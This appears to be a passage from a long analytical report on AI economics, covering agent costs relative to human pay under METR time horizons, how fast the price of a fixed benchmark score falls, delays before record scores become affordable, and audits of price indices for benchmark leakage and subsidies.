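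That mismatch in length inflates the hourly cost by a factor of only 2.5. The rest of the gap comes from using a budget large enough for expensive runs instead of the cost of a typical run. If nine runs cost $1 each and the tenth costs $10, completing all ten requires a limit of $10 per run, but the average cost is $1.90.

The Redwood analysis applied a version of Ord's method to its own data and got costs of $5 to $59 an hour, which is 9 to 64 times the median hourly cost of successful runs near each model's horizon. An error that varies this much between models could create or hide a trend.

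The criticism is right about what a company would pay for typical work. Ord's budget is still useful as a measure of how much a user must be willing to risk on a single task to get the horizon that METR reports. Expensive successes on long tasks helped set that horizon, and a median taken near it leaves most of them out. Redwood checked for this by looking at successful runs of all lengths, and found that the cost ratio falls as tasks get longer. But models complete few long tasks, and those are probably the ones that are cheap for them, so the fall doesn't show that long tasks are generally better value.

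Ord commented on a draft of the analysis, but the analysis doesn't include a reply from him. In a discussion of his own essay, he agreed that his subset of METR's data was enough to raise the question but not really to answer it.

### Progress under a spending limit

The Redwood analysis also estimates how fast horizons would have grown if companies had refused to spend more than a set share of human cost. For tasks of a given length, it calculates

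P(pass and affordable) = P(pass) × P(affordable, given a pass)

The affordable horizon is the longest task length at which the probability that an agent passes, multiplied by the probability that a pass fits the budget, is at least 50%. The two probabilities need separate curves because longer tasks are harder to pass, but the passes are more likely to fit the budget, which grows with task length.

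Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model passes 60% of two-hour tasks and 90% of those passes are within budget. It then passes 54% of two-hour tasks within budget, which is above the 50% threshold, so two hours is affordable. If it passes 50% of three-hour tasks and 94% of those passes are within budget, it passes only 47% within budget. Its ordinary horizon is therefore three hours, and its affordable horizon is somewhat shorter.

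The horizon doubled every 3.0 to 3.3 months, whether spending was unlimited or capped at 1/4, 1/8 or 1/32 of human cost. At $120 an hour, the tightest cap allows $3.75 for each hour of human work. These doubling times lengthen the horizon about 12-fold to 16-fold a year. Requiring an 80% chance of success instead of 50% gives doubling times of 2.8 to 3.1 months.

This is stronger evidence against Ord's conclusion than the flat cost ratio. If agents had achieved longer horizons by costing a growing share of human pay, a tight cost limit would have reduced the newest models' horizons most and flattened the trend. The main weakness is that tighter limits exclude some models altogether. The remaining models show how fast the best-value agents improved, but with so few points, a close fit to a straight line could be luck.

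### When retries stop paying

If an agent costs 3% as much as a person, a company can run it several times on a task and still pay less. How much longer a task the agent can complete with these extra attempts depends on how quickly its success rate falls as tasks get longer. Ord had earlier proposed a simple model in which an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute that a task would take a human. Its success rate is then 50% on tasks at its horizon, 25% on tasks twice as long and 12.5% on tasks three times as long.

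Ord now thinks that a later reanalysis is probably right, in which the chance of failing declines as the task goes on. The next table applies both patterns to an agent that costs 3% of human pay per attempt, including failed attempts:

| Task length | Cost per success, constant chance of failing | Cost per success, declining chance of failing |
|---|---|---|
| At the horizon | 6% of human cost | 6% |
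| 3 times the horizon | 24% | 11% |
| 5 times the horizon | 96% | 19% |

If an agent's chance of failing stays constant throughout a task, it stops being cheaper than a person on tasks longer than about five times its horizon. Cutting its price tenfold would raise that limit only to a little over eight times its horizon. Lengthening the horizon therefore does much more than cutting the price to extend the range of tasks agents can do economically.

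The calculation assumes that someone can recognise a success at no cost and that each attempt has an independent chance of succeeding. The second assumption is too optimistic. METR found that GPT-5 failed every attempt at about a third of the tasks near its horizon, so retrying those tasks would only add to the cost.

### Estimated prices and different software

METR's records give only a total token count for most runs, without separating input from output. The Redwood analysis multiplies that total by the plain average of the input and output prices, which assumes equal numbers of input and output tokens. At $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, the average is $6 per million. If 90% of the tokens were input, the true figure would be $2.80. The approximation was reasonable on the few tasks for which METR had recorded exact costs. Any error would distort the trend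 only if the mix of input and output had changed over time.

The analysis takes most prices from OpenRouter, a service that resells access to many models, where Claude 3.5 Sonnet costs twice what Anthropic charges. Overstating the cost of an early model makes later ones look cheaper by comparison, which could hide part of a rise in cost. But a factor of two on one model probably can't account for the whole result.

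The agents also ran on different software. For Claude Opus 4.5, METR (2026) used a simple loop called ReAct, in which the agent acts, looks at the result and acts again. For GPT-5 it used Triframe, in which one set of subagents suggests a strategy, another proposes several actions and a third rates them before the agent acts. Part of any difference in cost between the two models therefore comes from METR's choice of software. With GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a limitation of OpenAI's interface made the agent use more tokens per action. METR warns that direct comparisons of token use between models can mislead.

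Counting only tokens can also leave out much of an agent's cost. METR recommends including all costs, such as those of running experiments. In its NanoGPT test, chip rental raised the total cost of most runs to roughly 3 to 10 times the inference cost. Human workers need chips for their experiments too, so including chip rental wouldn't necessarily raise the ratio of agent cost to human cost by that much.

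### No baseline from before 2024

The affordable-horizon trend starts in 2024, so it can't show whether progress at a fixed share of human cost sped up. Its doubling times are close to the 89 days METR found for the same period without a cost limit, which suggests that rising costs relative to human pay explain little of the fast growth since 2024.

GPT-4 shows why an earlier baseline matters. Its horizon was 3.5 minutes, which is $7 of human work at $120 an hour, so a limit of 1/32 of the human cost is about 22 cents. If most of its successful runs cost less than that, the limit would hardly have mattered in 2023, and the affordable horizon would have started near 3.5 minutes. If they cost more, GPT-4's affordable horizon was shorter or didn't exist, and some of the growth that followed came from agents becoming cheap enough to fit under the limit. Some of METR's GPT-4 runs have no token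 count, so the Redwood analysis had to exclude them.

### What larger budgets buy

If agents cost only a few percent of human pay, users could spend much more on each task. On METR's tasks, the extra spending would have improved the results of late-2025 models only a little. Opus 4.5's measured time horizon barely changed when METR ran it in Anthropic's Claude Code software with a budget of 32 million tokens instead of 8 million. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max also had 32 million tokens per attempt, but METR saw only modest gains beyond 5 million.

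More elaborate software didn't help either. Opus 4.5 did better with Claude Code than with the simple loop in 50.7% of random resamples of the results, close to the 50% expected if the two worked equally well. GPT-5 did better with OpenAI's Codex software than with Triframe in only 14.5% of resamples.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found much larger effects on cybersecurity tasks. From its fitted trend, AISI estimates that raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens lengthened the 80% horizon of the best recent models from roughly 2 hours to 14. In separate cybersecurity tests with the same 50-million-token limit, AISI reports that runs cost about $10 on average and always less than $60. Fourteen hours of an engineer's work would cost $1,680 at $120 an hour, so even a $60 run would cost less than 4% as much. The models and token prices may differ between the two sets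 of tests, but agents evidently could use much larger budgets and still cost far less than people.

AISI found that a task that takes people twice as long needs at most about twice as many tokens, which also suggests that costs don't grow faster than task length. But this finding is based on the successful runs that used the fewest tokens across all the models tested, so it has the same selection problem as the Redwood data, and it doesn't account for the price of a token.

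The benefit of a larger token budget varies even among programming benchmarks. McFadyen and colleagues found that going from 7.3 million to 10 million tokens added 1.3 percentage points on TerminalBench, where agents complete tasks through a computer's command line. Going from 16 million to 30 million added 0.3 points on SWE-Bench Pro, a harder benchmark related to SWE-bench Verified. The TerminalBench gain came from a small budget increase, and at the same rates, a tenfold increase would add about 9 points on TerminalBench and about 1 on SWE-Bench Pro. All six models were still improving on TerminalBench when they reached the token limit.

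*Many Benchmarks Scores Would Appear Much Higher If You Let The AIs Use Adequate Labor* argues that comparisons with people often give agents too small a budget. On PaperBench, where agents try to reproduce machine-learning papers, people scored about twice as high as the best agent but had four times as long. The best models available when OpenAI published the test in April 2025 stopped improving after a few hours of work. According to the essay, models from April 2026 would probably make much better use of a larger budget, which fits AISI's finding that newer models gain more from extra tokens.

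Ord guesses that returns will fall slightly once an agent's reasoning no longer fits in its context window, the amount of text it can take in at once. GPT-5.6 Sol's window holds 1 million tokens, after which the agent has to work from a summary of its earlier reasoning. McFadyen and colleagues had agents summarise their work whenever the text passed 130,000 tokens, and many kept improving up to budgets of millions of tokens. Summaries therefore don't stop progress, although the test doesn't show how much better the agents would have done without them.

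The Redwood analysis only tightened the spending limit, so it doesn't show how fast horizons would grow if companies spent as much on agents as on people. If newer models gain more from large budgets on most work, horizons would grow faster at that level of spending than at 3%. The gains can also run out long before spending reaches human levels. METR suggests that running an agent that beats a person on a $1,000 budget twice may not double the gain, because agents may find only certain kinds of improvement, leaving fewer for the second run to find.

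The NanoGPT results fit that explanation. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 sped up the training program by about 1% and 1.5%, and gives an estimate of $250,000 for the total human effort on the project. An agent that does an hour-long task for 3% of human pay may not be able to do a year-long project for the same percentage.

### Costs of the late-2026 models

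The Redwood method is hard to extend to newer models because it needs a reliable horizon and the token count of each run. METR still listed no horizon for GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.7 after its May 2026 update, and its task set couldn't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

Other cost figures for recent models are mixed. The Decoder reports Anthropic's claim that Claude Opus 5, released in July, scores twice as high as Opus 4.8 on Frontier-Bench at a lower cost per task. Anthropic also says that Opus 5 needs 26% fewer steps on average for similar performance. But Fable 5.2 costs $26.54 per task, which would buy about 13 minutes of an engineer's time at $120 an hour, while GPT-6.2 Sol costs 94 cents, which would buy 28 seconds. For these costs to be 3% of what a person would cost, Fable's average task would have to take a person more than seven hours and Sol's about 16 minutes. Both models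 took the same test, so the ratio must be well away from 3% for at least one of them.

If agents such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish a week's work, the same 3% ratio implies that a task costing $4,800 in wages would cost about $144 with an agent. A much higher cost would mean the flat trend had ended, even if Astra was still cheaper than the engineer.

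## How soon a record score becomes cheap

If an agent costs more than the worker it might replace, an employer can wait for the price to fall. How long the wait is depends on how fast the price of reaching a given score falls and how far it has to fall.

### From a price fall to a delay

Suppose the cheapest way to reach a score costs C per task when a model first reaches it, and a buyer can spend B. If the price falls by a factor of r each year, the buyer waits

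delay in years = log(C / B) / log(r)

If a score costs $100 per task at first, its price must fall 100-fold before someone with $1 per task can afford it. That takes about 1.8 years if the price falls 13-fold a year and 2.9 years if it falls 5-fold. At the 13-fold rate, a buyer with $10 per task waits only 11 months less than a buyer with $1.

The formula can also be used to calculate how fast the price fell. If the buyer with $1 could afford the $100 score after two years, the price fell tenfold a year. This calculation needs the starting price as well as the delay, since some scores become affordable within months just because they were never very expensive.

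### Epoch AI's 2026 estimate

The most thorough estimate of r comes from Roodman and Emberson's Epoch AI report, *The plunging price of thought* (2026). They found the cheapest way to reach a given score at different dates since 2023 on five benchmarks covering mathematics, the hard sciences and games such as chess. They measured cost per question, so their estimate includes savings from shorter answers. The main series follows models that score at least 81.25% on GPQA Diamond, according to TechSpot's *The cost of AI performance is falling so fast* (2026).

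On average, the price of a fixed score fell 47% a quarter. Four such falls leave about 8% of the original price, which is the 13-fold yearly fall. On a logarithmic scale, that is about four times as fast as the fall in the cost of DNA sequencing and 18 times as fast as that of lithium batteries. The rate varied by subject, as Roodman and Bye report in their summary:

| Benchmarks | Fall per quarter | Fall per year | Time for a hundredfold fall |
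|---|---|---|---|
| Games | 39–43% | 7- to 10-fold | 2.0–2.4 years |
| All five | 47% | 13-fold | 1.8 years |
| Mathematics | 50–52% | 16- to 19-fold | 1.6–1.7 years |

These averages include long periods when costs barely fell. TechSpot reports that costs on FrontierMath changed little between 2025 and 2026, then dropped sharply in mid-2026. The formula therefore predicts the average delay across many scores better than the delay for any one score.

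### How the fall slows with age

In Roodman and Bye's data, the cost of reaching a given score falls by 66% a quarter (75-fold a year) when the score is new, but by 32% a quarter (4.7-fold a year) two years later. The next table shows how this slowdown affects the delay before a record score becomes cheap. The middle column assumes that the fall in cost slows steadily for two years and then continues at 4.7-fold a year.

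| Price fall needed | Constant 13-fold a year | Fast at first, then slower | Constant 5-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10-fold | 11 months | 7 months | 17 months |
| 100-fold | 22 months | 16 months | 34 months |
| 1,000-fold | 32 months | 32 months | 52 months |
| 10,000-fold | 43 months | 50 months | 69 months |

The average rate overstates the wait for a tenfold or hundredfold fall in cost, but understates it for scores that start out extremely expensive. It is also unreliable for anyone who starts waiting late, since a two-year-old score takes about three more years to become another hundred times cheaper.

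Roodman and Bye suggest that a company can briefly charge a premium for a score nobody else can match, until competition and better technology bring the price down. If so, part of the early fall in price comes from a shrinking profit margin. Another possibility is that developers set records with large models at high effort, which makes it easy to cut the cost substantially afterwards.

A score's age may also explain less of the slowdown than it seems to. The data cover about three years, and any score that was two years old by mid-2026 dates from mid-2024 or earlier, before the first reasoning models. The 4.7-fold figure therefore describes scores that older models reached with short answers. Scores that first required long reasoning might keep getting cheaper for longer, because later models can also save by shortening the reasoning, but those scores are still too recent to check.

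### Thirty cents to four hundredths of a cent

Roodman and Bye illustrate the trend with a score of 75% on GPQA Diamond. An OpenAI model reached it in January 2025 for about 30 cents per question, and GPT-5.6 Luna matched it just under 18 months later for $0.0004. The cost fell 725-fold, or about 80-fold a year, which is roughly six times the average rate.

The summary calls the earlier model o3 and dates its release to 31 January 2025. *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly* (Tabarrok, 2026) and TechSpot repeat the name. But Epoch AI's own table of models lists that date for o3-mini, a smaller model, and dates o3 to 16 April. Artificial Analysis also dates o3-mini to 31 January.

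The date therefore suggests the model was o3-mini, but the cost doesn't fit that model well. Artificial Analysis lists o3-mini at $4.40 per million output tokens, so 30 cents would pay for about 68,000 tokens per multiple-choice question. If it wrote 10,000 tokens, the question cost about 4.4 cents and the price fell only about 110-fold. If the model was the full o3, the 30-cent cost may be right, but the fall took about 15 months instead of 18. Either the name and date or the cost probably needs correcting.

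Luna's figure depends on OpenAI's 80% price cut of 30 July 2026. The cut lowered the price of a million input tokens from $1 to $0.20 and of a million output tokens from $6 to $1.20 (Woolf, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic cut their LLM prices by up to 80%*). It came one day short of 18 months after 31 January 2025, which matches the summary's "just under 18 months". The token counts also fit the new price, at which $0.0004 buys at most 333 output tokens, a short answer for a reasoning model, compared with 67 at the old price.

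At Luna's launch price, the same answer would have cost about $0.002, a roughly 145-fold fall from 30 cents. The pattern of fast early falls and slower later ones predicts a fall of about 136-fold over 18 months. So if the 30-cent figure is right, the example was close to typical until OpenAI cut its price, and that one-day cut accounts for the remaining factor of five.

### Why the 2025 estimate ran as high as 900-fold

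In March 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the price of reaching a given score fell by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the score. For GPT-4's score on GPQA Diamond, the factor was 40. These estimates, which are still cited, are a poor guide to how long a buyer will wait for a record score to become cheap.

The top of the range, a price fall of roughly 900-fold a year, comes from a series of four models that spans only seven months. Matching GPT-4o's 53% on GPQA Diamond cost $7.50 per million tokens in May 2024 and $0.12 in December, when Microsoft's small model Phi 4 came out. Epoch's trend line through the four models falls about 53-fold over that period, which gives the 900-fold figure when extrapolated to a full year. Since prices fall fastest when a score is new, this extrapolation exaggerates the yearly fall. Epoch warned at the time that the fastest drops were recent and might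 not persist.

The estimate also used the price per token, so it left out the extra cost of longer answers. The price series included no reasoning models, and the highest GPQA Diamond score whose price Epoch tracked was 56%, set by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The estimate therefore excluded the scores that first became possible through long reasoning, where answer length affects cost the most.

In February 2026 Epoch AI itself called the older estimate less than ideal evidence for these reasons, and because models trained with benchmarks in mind may have inflated it. Epoch AI replaced it with the rough range of 5-fold to 10-fold a year, which Gundlach and colleagues also reached. The September figure of 13-fold is a little higher, but far below most of the 2025 range. A hundredfold fall would take eight months at 900-fold a year and about 22 months at 13-fold.

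### Delays on home computers and in small models

Researchers have also measured delays without using prices, for example by looking only at models that run on a computer someone already owns. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* (2025) reports that the best open models that run on a consumer graphics card trail the frontier by a year or less on GPQA, MMLU, Artificial Analysis's index and LMArena, where people vote between two models' answers. Because the card has limited memory, this delay mostly measures how quickly developers can fit a given ability into a small model.

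OpenAI reports a similar delay, saying that Luna performs about as well as frontier models from a year earlier at roughly 6% of the cost per task. That is a 17-fold fall in a year, close to Epoch's average, although OpenAI chose the comparison and made it after cutting Luna's price.

As a third check, the next table pairs each of several small commercial models with an earlier model that scored at least as high on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The delays are minimums, because another model may have reached the same score before the one listed.

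| Small model | Released | Score | Earlier model with at least that score | Minimum delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano | August 2025 | 141 | o3-mini (January 2025) | 6 months |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | October 2025 | 143 | o3 (April 2025) | 6 months |
| GPT-5.4 nano | March 2026 | 146 | o3 (April 2025) | 11 months |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | July 2026 | 156 | Gemini 3.1 Pro (February 2026) | 5 months |

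These delays are uncertain because the scores used to calculate them are uncertain. The interval for GPT-5.4 nano's score runs from about 143 to 154. At the record's recent pace of 15.5 points a year, a 4-point error in a score changes the delay by about three months.

The small models also differ in price. In Epoch's 2025 price table, GPT-4o mini cost $0.26 per million tokens, assuming three input tokens for every output token. At the same ratio, Luna cost $2.25 at launch and $0.45 after the price cut. Luna's delay may therefore be short partly because OpenAI launched a more expensive model at the cheap end of its range.

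### Open-weight models are close behind but not always cheap

The shortest published delay is for open-weight models. Epoch AI estimates that since January 2026 the best of them have trailed the best closed models by four months on average, or 8 points on its index.

The 8-point gap and the four-month delay don't quite match. At 15.5 points a year, the record takes about six months to rise 8 points. Rising that much in four months implies a pace of 24 points a year, so the record may have risen unusually fast in that period. Records also arrive in jumps, and a single large jump can immediately widen the gap in points without changing the delay much. The open-weight model Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 in April 2026, still below the 153.5 that Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored the previous November, so in that case the delay was at least five months.

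This figure measures when anyone can download a model of a given ability, not when someone on a small budget can run it. Alibaba's Qwen3-235B, for example, uses only 22 billion of its 235 billion parameters for each token, which keeps the computation low, but the hardware has to hold all 235 billion. Even at half a byte each, they take up about 118 gigabytes, several times the memory of a home graphics card. Google's Gemma 4, with 31 billion parameters, would need about 16 gigabytes. Both models are open-weight, but only Gemma is small enough for an ordinary gaming computer.

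Companies can also sell closed models very cheaply. Woolf points out that on OpenAI's own chart of quality against cost per task, the closed model Luna was better value than the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro only because of the 80% price cut. Tabarrok argues that open models are less of a threat to frontier developers than they appear, because those developers' prices are falling.

Some models can need far more hardware than others, whatever their licences. Epoch estimates that the AI chips shipped through 2027 could run 30 to 60 million agents at once on Claude Fable 5, or 1.9 billion on DeepSeek V4 Pro (Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Each DeepSeek agent would therefore use about a thirtieth to a sixtieth as much chip capacity as a Fable agent. The difference comes from the models' size and design. A company could build a closed model that needs as little hardware as DeepSeek, or publish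 the weights of one that needs as much as Fable.

The four-month lag is therefore best treated as a lower limit on how long it takes before a model that matches a record score is cheap to run on one's own hardware. For someone with a small budget, the consumer-card figure of up to a year is closer to the actual delay.

### Whether the delay is growing

Whether affordable capability speeds up as much as peak capability depends on how the delay between them changes. If the delay stays at one year, affordable models follow the record's path a year later, including any speed-up in full. In that case, the speed-up that Epoch places in April 2024 would have reached affordable scores around April 2025.

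If affordable models trail the record by a constant delay, the gap in points still widens when the record starts rising faster. A one-year delay equals 8.3 points on the index at the record's pace before the bend, and 15.5 points at its pace afterwards.

The delay grows if each new record costs more to reach than the last and prices don't fall faster to compensate. Suppose the cost of record-setting models rises g-fold a year. Each year's record then has to fall by an additional factor of g to fit the same budget, which adds

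extra delay per year = log(g) / log(r)

If the cost of a record score triples each year and prices fall 13-fold, the delay before a record becomes affordable grows by about 0.43 years, or five months, every year. For example, if this year's record takes one year to become affordable, next year's will take 1.43 years. Affordable capability then makes one year of the record's progress every 1.43 years, or 70% of the record's speed. If the cost of a record score rises 18-fold a year instead, the delay grows by more than 13 months every year and affordable capability advances at 47% of the record's speed.

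Those two growth rates are the ends of the range Gundlach and colleagues found up to November 2025. On their figures, the delay grew throughout that period. It would have stayed constant only if prices had fallen faster and faster. Epoch's coarser evidence of a 13-fold yearly fall since 2021 suggests they didn't, at least on average.

CatalystNeuro's *What Happens When the Cost of Intelligence Drops 100x*, an August 2026 blog post that uses data from Artificial Analysis, claims that the fall in cost is now accelerating. By its calculation, a level of ability that cost $1.22 per task in February cost 2.2 cents in August, a 56-fold drop in under six months. The cheaper model is probably Luna, whose price was cut fivefold during those months. If so, the cost would have fallen about 11-fold without the cut. At the rate Epoch found for new scores, cost falls almost 9-fold in half a year. The post's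 data therefore fit the ordinary pattern for a new score plus one unusually large price cut, and are weak evidence of acceleration.

The directly measured delays don't show a trend. In the table of small models, the minimum delay goes from six months to eleven, then down to five. Epoch's figure for consumer cards is a single estimate of a year or less, and its open-weight figure is an average over a few months of 2026. None of these measurements follows one fixed budget over several years, as it would need to do to show the delay growing by five months a year.

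The newest records don't show a clear trend. Claude Opus 5.5 held the top score on Artificial Analysis's index in October at $10.04 per task, and Claude Fable 5.2 took it in November at $26.54. If prices fall 13-fold a year, Opus's score will cost $1 per task about 11 months after its record and Fable's about 15 months after, so the change of record-holder lengthened the delay by more than four months. Prices typically fall faster for new scores, and at that faster rate Fable's score could cost $1 per task by October 2027, about 11 months after its record. On the circuit-design benchmark, by contrast, Gemini 4 Carbon set its record at about a third of the cost of reaching 90% in June. Records like that shorten the delay, and if they became common, affordable capability would start to catch up with the top scores.

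## Whether prices and benchmark scores measure the right thing

The price falls and delays calculated so far all depend on posted prices and benchmark scores. Zhu, a researcher at Oxford, built a price index from the same two kinds of data and then audited it, which helps show how far to trust each kind. The index combines 21,024 posted prices for 3,208 models, from February 2024 to August 2026, with 4,605 scores on 64 benchmarks. Like the Epoch Capabilities Index, it uses item response theory to place models on one scale of ability.

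### The same model and the same ability

Statistical agencies usually measure software prices by following each product's own price. By that method AI barely gets cheaper, because developers tend to leave a model's price alone and bring out a better model at a similar price. To count the improvement, Zhu fits

log(price) = α + β·θ + δ

where θ is a model's ability, β is how steeply prices rise with ability, and δ is a separate number for each month. The change in δ between two months is the change in price at constant ability.

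Suppose that in 2025 a model with an ability of 1 costs $1 and each additional unit of ability doubles the price, so a model with an ability of 2 costs $2. In 2026 the seller replaces the $2 model with one that has an ability of 4, at the same price. No model's own price has changed, but an ability of 4 would have cost $8 at 2025 prices, so the quality-adjusted price has fallen by 75%.

Zhu reports yearly rates in log points. A fall of x log points leaves e^(−x) of the original price, so a fall of 0.10 is a drop of about 10%, but a fall of 0.73 is a drop of about 52%. The table converts the figures from the paper's first version (September 2026) and its November revision, and adds two faster estimates for comparison.

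| Measure | Log points a year | Yearly fall | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same model, September version | 0.10 | 9% | 1.1 |
| Same model, November version | 0.07 | 7% | 1.1 |
| Same ability, September version | 0.73 | 52% | 2.1 |
| Same ability, November version | 0.51 | 40% | 1.7 |
| Price of a GPQA Diamond score (the MIT group) | 1.67 | 81% | 5.3 |
| Price of a score on five benchmarks (Roodman and Bye) | 2.56 | 92% | 13 |

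The drop from 0.73 to 0.51 comes from leaving out August 2026. Zhu took earlier prices from archived web pages but read most of the August prices from live pages, which labelled the models differently. Only 9 listings appeared in both July and August. The two versions' rates together imply that the index fell by about a third in August, but the typical model on sale in both months did not change price. The November version therefore stops in July.

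### The withdrawn result on the price per task

The September version also reported that the price per completed task had stopped falling. Zhu withdrew that result in November, so it no longer counts as evidence that buyers miss out on falling token prices.

The price per task here is each model's token price multiplied by the number of tokens it used per task in Artificial Analysis's tests. At constant ability, the price per token fell 40% a year while the price per task rose 60%. Tokens per task must therefore have grown about 2.7-fold a year, since 0.6 × 2.7 is about 1.6.

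The estimate was uncertain from the start, with an interval running from a 36% yearly fall to a fourfold rise. Zhu estimated the index in overlapping seven-month windows, but with thirteen-month windows the price per task fell faster than the price per token. Artificial Analysis began publishing token use only in mid-2026 and measured each older model once, so the data can't show whether a model's token use fell over its life.

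Token prices can still mislead in either direction. The Signal, a newsletter, reports that the research company AlphaSense ran 246 financial-analysis tasks on several models. Claude Opus 4.8 cost about half as much in total as the Chinese model Kimi K3, although its output tokens cost $25 per million and Kimi's cost $15. If output made up most of the bill, Kimi produced more than three times as many output tokens. AI Builders Digest (2026) points out that two models can also split the same text into different numbers of tokens. This affects comparisons at equal token counts as well as comparisons of price.

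### Why other estimates are so much faster

Prices fall faster for a buyer who always switches to the cheapest model that reaches a given score than for the market as a whole. Zhu's index covers the whole market, including many models that are poor value. In the September version, a model one standard deviation more capable cost 120% more in the earliest data and 57% more in the latest. The index uses that modest premium to value each new generation's improvement, so it falls slowly even when capabilities rise fast.

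This explains less of the gap than it first seems to. When Zhu followed only the cheapest models, prices fell by 0.46 to 0.84 log points a year, or 37% to 57%. The pattern seems similar in the MIT data, where including every model slowed the fall on GPQA Diamond only from 5.3-fold to 3.8-fold a year.

Whether cost is measured per token or per task probably matters more. In Epoch AI's FrontierMath example, token prices rose almost threefold from o4-mini to GPT-5.2, but the cost of reaching the same score fell threefold. CatalystNeuro used measured costs per task and found that a given level of ability cost about a thirtieth of what it had a year earlier. Its data came from Artificial Analysis, which also supplied most of Zhu's prices, so the method must account for much of the difference between their results.

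The estimates also cover different periods. Zhu's main estimate runs from January 2025 to July 2026 and probably excludes OpenAI's fivefold price cut for GPT-5.6 Luna at the end of that month. Without that cut, CatalystNeuro's thirtyfold fall would probably have been about sixfold. Epoch's 13-fold average includes many scores that were new when tracking began, and the cost of reaching a score falls fastest when the score is new.

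Finally, Zhu's 64 benchmarks cover many more kinds of task than Epoch's five. Prices fell fastest on mathematics in both the Epoch and MIT studies, so a broader set of tests should give a slower average decline.

The cost per question of the cheapest qualifying model is the right measure of affordable capability, which favours the range of 5-fold to 13-fold a year. Zhu's rate better describes how prices change across the market. Neither gives a firm baseline from before the 2024 bend, because Zhu's main estimate starts after it and, as TechSpot notes, Epoch's figures from before 2023 rely partly on extrapolated trends.

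Records of actual spending give a third set of numbers. Ramp, a company that manages corporate spending, found that the average price American businesses paid per million tokens fell from $1.15 in March 2026 to 68 cents in September, according to Fortune (2026). *The AI boom has a new complication* (Phillips, 2026) reports that a separate index from the firm Silicon Data fell 54% between late May and October.

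These averages fall whenever customers switch to cheaper models, whether or not those models are as good. They also fall when agents work in longer sessions, because more of the tokens are then stored input, which is billed at a discount. The average price per token can therefore drop while every task costs as much as before. Measuring from a peak also exaggerates the trend. The data do show that many buyers switch. Frontier models' share of use fell from about 53% in early August to 45% in September, so the price of the cheapest adequate model matters for real purchases.

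### The same ranking with a different speed

Benchmark questions can leak into training data, and a model that has seen them scores above its true ability. Zhu looked for signs of leakage in the ten benchmarks that link older and newer models on the ability scale. The best test compares models released before and after a benchmark's publication, but seven of the ten had too few earlier models for this. On the other three (WeirdML, a mock AIME and METR's time horizons), scores shifted in ways that overall ability didn't predict.

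A second test, which compares models by year of release, worked for nine of the ten benchmarks. It flagged six for possible leaks, even after allowing for scores that bunch up near 100%. The six include MMLU and GPQA Diamond, and the main price series in both the Epoch and MIT studies is based on GPQA Diamond. A flag doesn't prove a leak, since newer models also differ from older ones in how developers trained them.

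Zhu then rebuilt the ability scale without the six flagged benchmarks. The models' ranking barely changed (the correlation was 0.998), but in the September version the quality-adjusted price fell 0.49 log points a year more slowly.

Suppose that in the invented example, removing the suspect benchmarks lowers the 2026 model's estimated ability from 4 to 3. The model still ranks above both 2025 models. But an ability of 3 would have cost $4 at 2025 prices, so the price has fallen by 50% instead of 75%. Stretching the whole scale evenly would not change the result, because β would adjust. The result changes when the gap between generations shrinks relative to the gaps between models sold at the same time.

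The size of the effect depends on how the index handles uncertainty about ability. The November version compares several ways of doing this, including these two:

| How ability enters the index | All benchmarks | Without the six | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best estimate, treated as exact | 0.89 | 0.38 | 0.51 |
| Twenty plausible values for each model | 0.51 | 0.34 | 0.17 |

Zhu had chosen the second method in advance, and under it the difference is too uncertain to show that the benchmarks matter. Under other methods in the revision, the difference is 0.40 or more. In every case, the central estimate shows prices falling more slowly without the flagged benchmarks, which suggests that these benchmarks make prices seem to fall too fast.

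Estimates that track the price of reaching one fixed score don't depend on how an ability scale is spaced, but leaked questions can still distort them. If a cheap new model saw some GPQA Diamond questions in training, it would reach 75% sooner than it should, and the price of that score would appear to drop too early.

The more serious implication is for the speed-up itself, because the slopes of the Epoch Capabilities Index before and after the bend both depend on how far apart it places successive models. The measured speed-up could still be wrong even if the ranking of models passed every check. Zhu's scale and Epoch's rank models similarly, with a correlation of 0.93 across 504 models, but this too tests only the order.

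It isn't clear whether leaks make the measured speed-up look larger or smaller. If they mostly raised the scores of recent models, the later slope is too steep and the speed-up is overstated. But the flagged benchmarks are mostly old ones that distinguish early models, so removing them might flatten the earlier slope and make the speed-up look larger. Refitting Epoch's index without them and re-estimating the change in slope would settle this.

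METR's time horizon, whose growth also sped up, is less exposed to this problem because it is measured in human working time. Its tasks were among those that shifted unexpectedly in Zhu's before-and-after test, but developers' focus on coding agents could explain that even if no tasks leaked.

Zhu also found that the uncertainty in a model's ability was about twice as large for the weakest fifth of models as for the strongest, and twice as large for models from 2024 as for those from 2026. This is because researchers test recent frontier models more often. A test for acceleration at a fixed price needs cheap models and early models, which have the least reliable scores.

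### When prices differ from running costs

Nils Lehr, a reader of Roodman and Bye's summary, objected that if AI companies sell below cost, investors are subsidizing some of the fall in price. Lehr expected the curve to be much flatter with the companies' losses added. But only a growing subsidy would affect the trend. If prices went from 50% above cost to 50% below it over three years, that would account for a threefold fall, or about 1.4-fold a year. Running costs would still have fallen ninefold a year, compared with 13-fold for prices.

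Arize, a software vendor, suggests that people arguing over losses are confusing two businesses, flat-rate subscriptions and sales priced by the token. The price studies use token prices, so heavy losses on subscriptions wouldn't distort their results. Prices for open-weight models are a better check, because independent hosts can't sell below cost for long. In the MIT data, open-weight prices fell almost as fast as prices overall on GPQA Diamond, but not on AIME.

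Temporary discounts can also make prices seem to fall faster than they do. In August 2026, according to The Signal, DeepSeek released a version of V4 Pro at $0.87 per million output tokens and soon raised the price to $1.98, or $3.96 at busy times. Google launched Gemini 3.7 Flash at half the price it had announced for January 2027. A study that uses the lowest price ever posted would count both discounts as lasting progress.

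High margins at launch have a similar effect. If a company sells a record-setting model at five times its running cost, and competition has removed that margin a year later, a 13-fold fall in price reflects only a 2.6-fold fall in running cost. The investor Tunguz thinks list prices reflect strategy, with companies cutting them when they want market share and raising them when they need margin.

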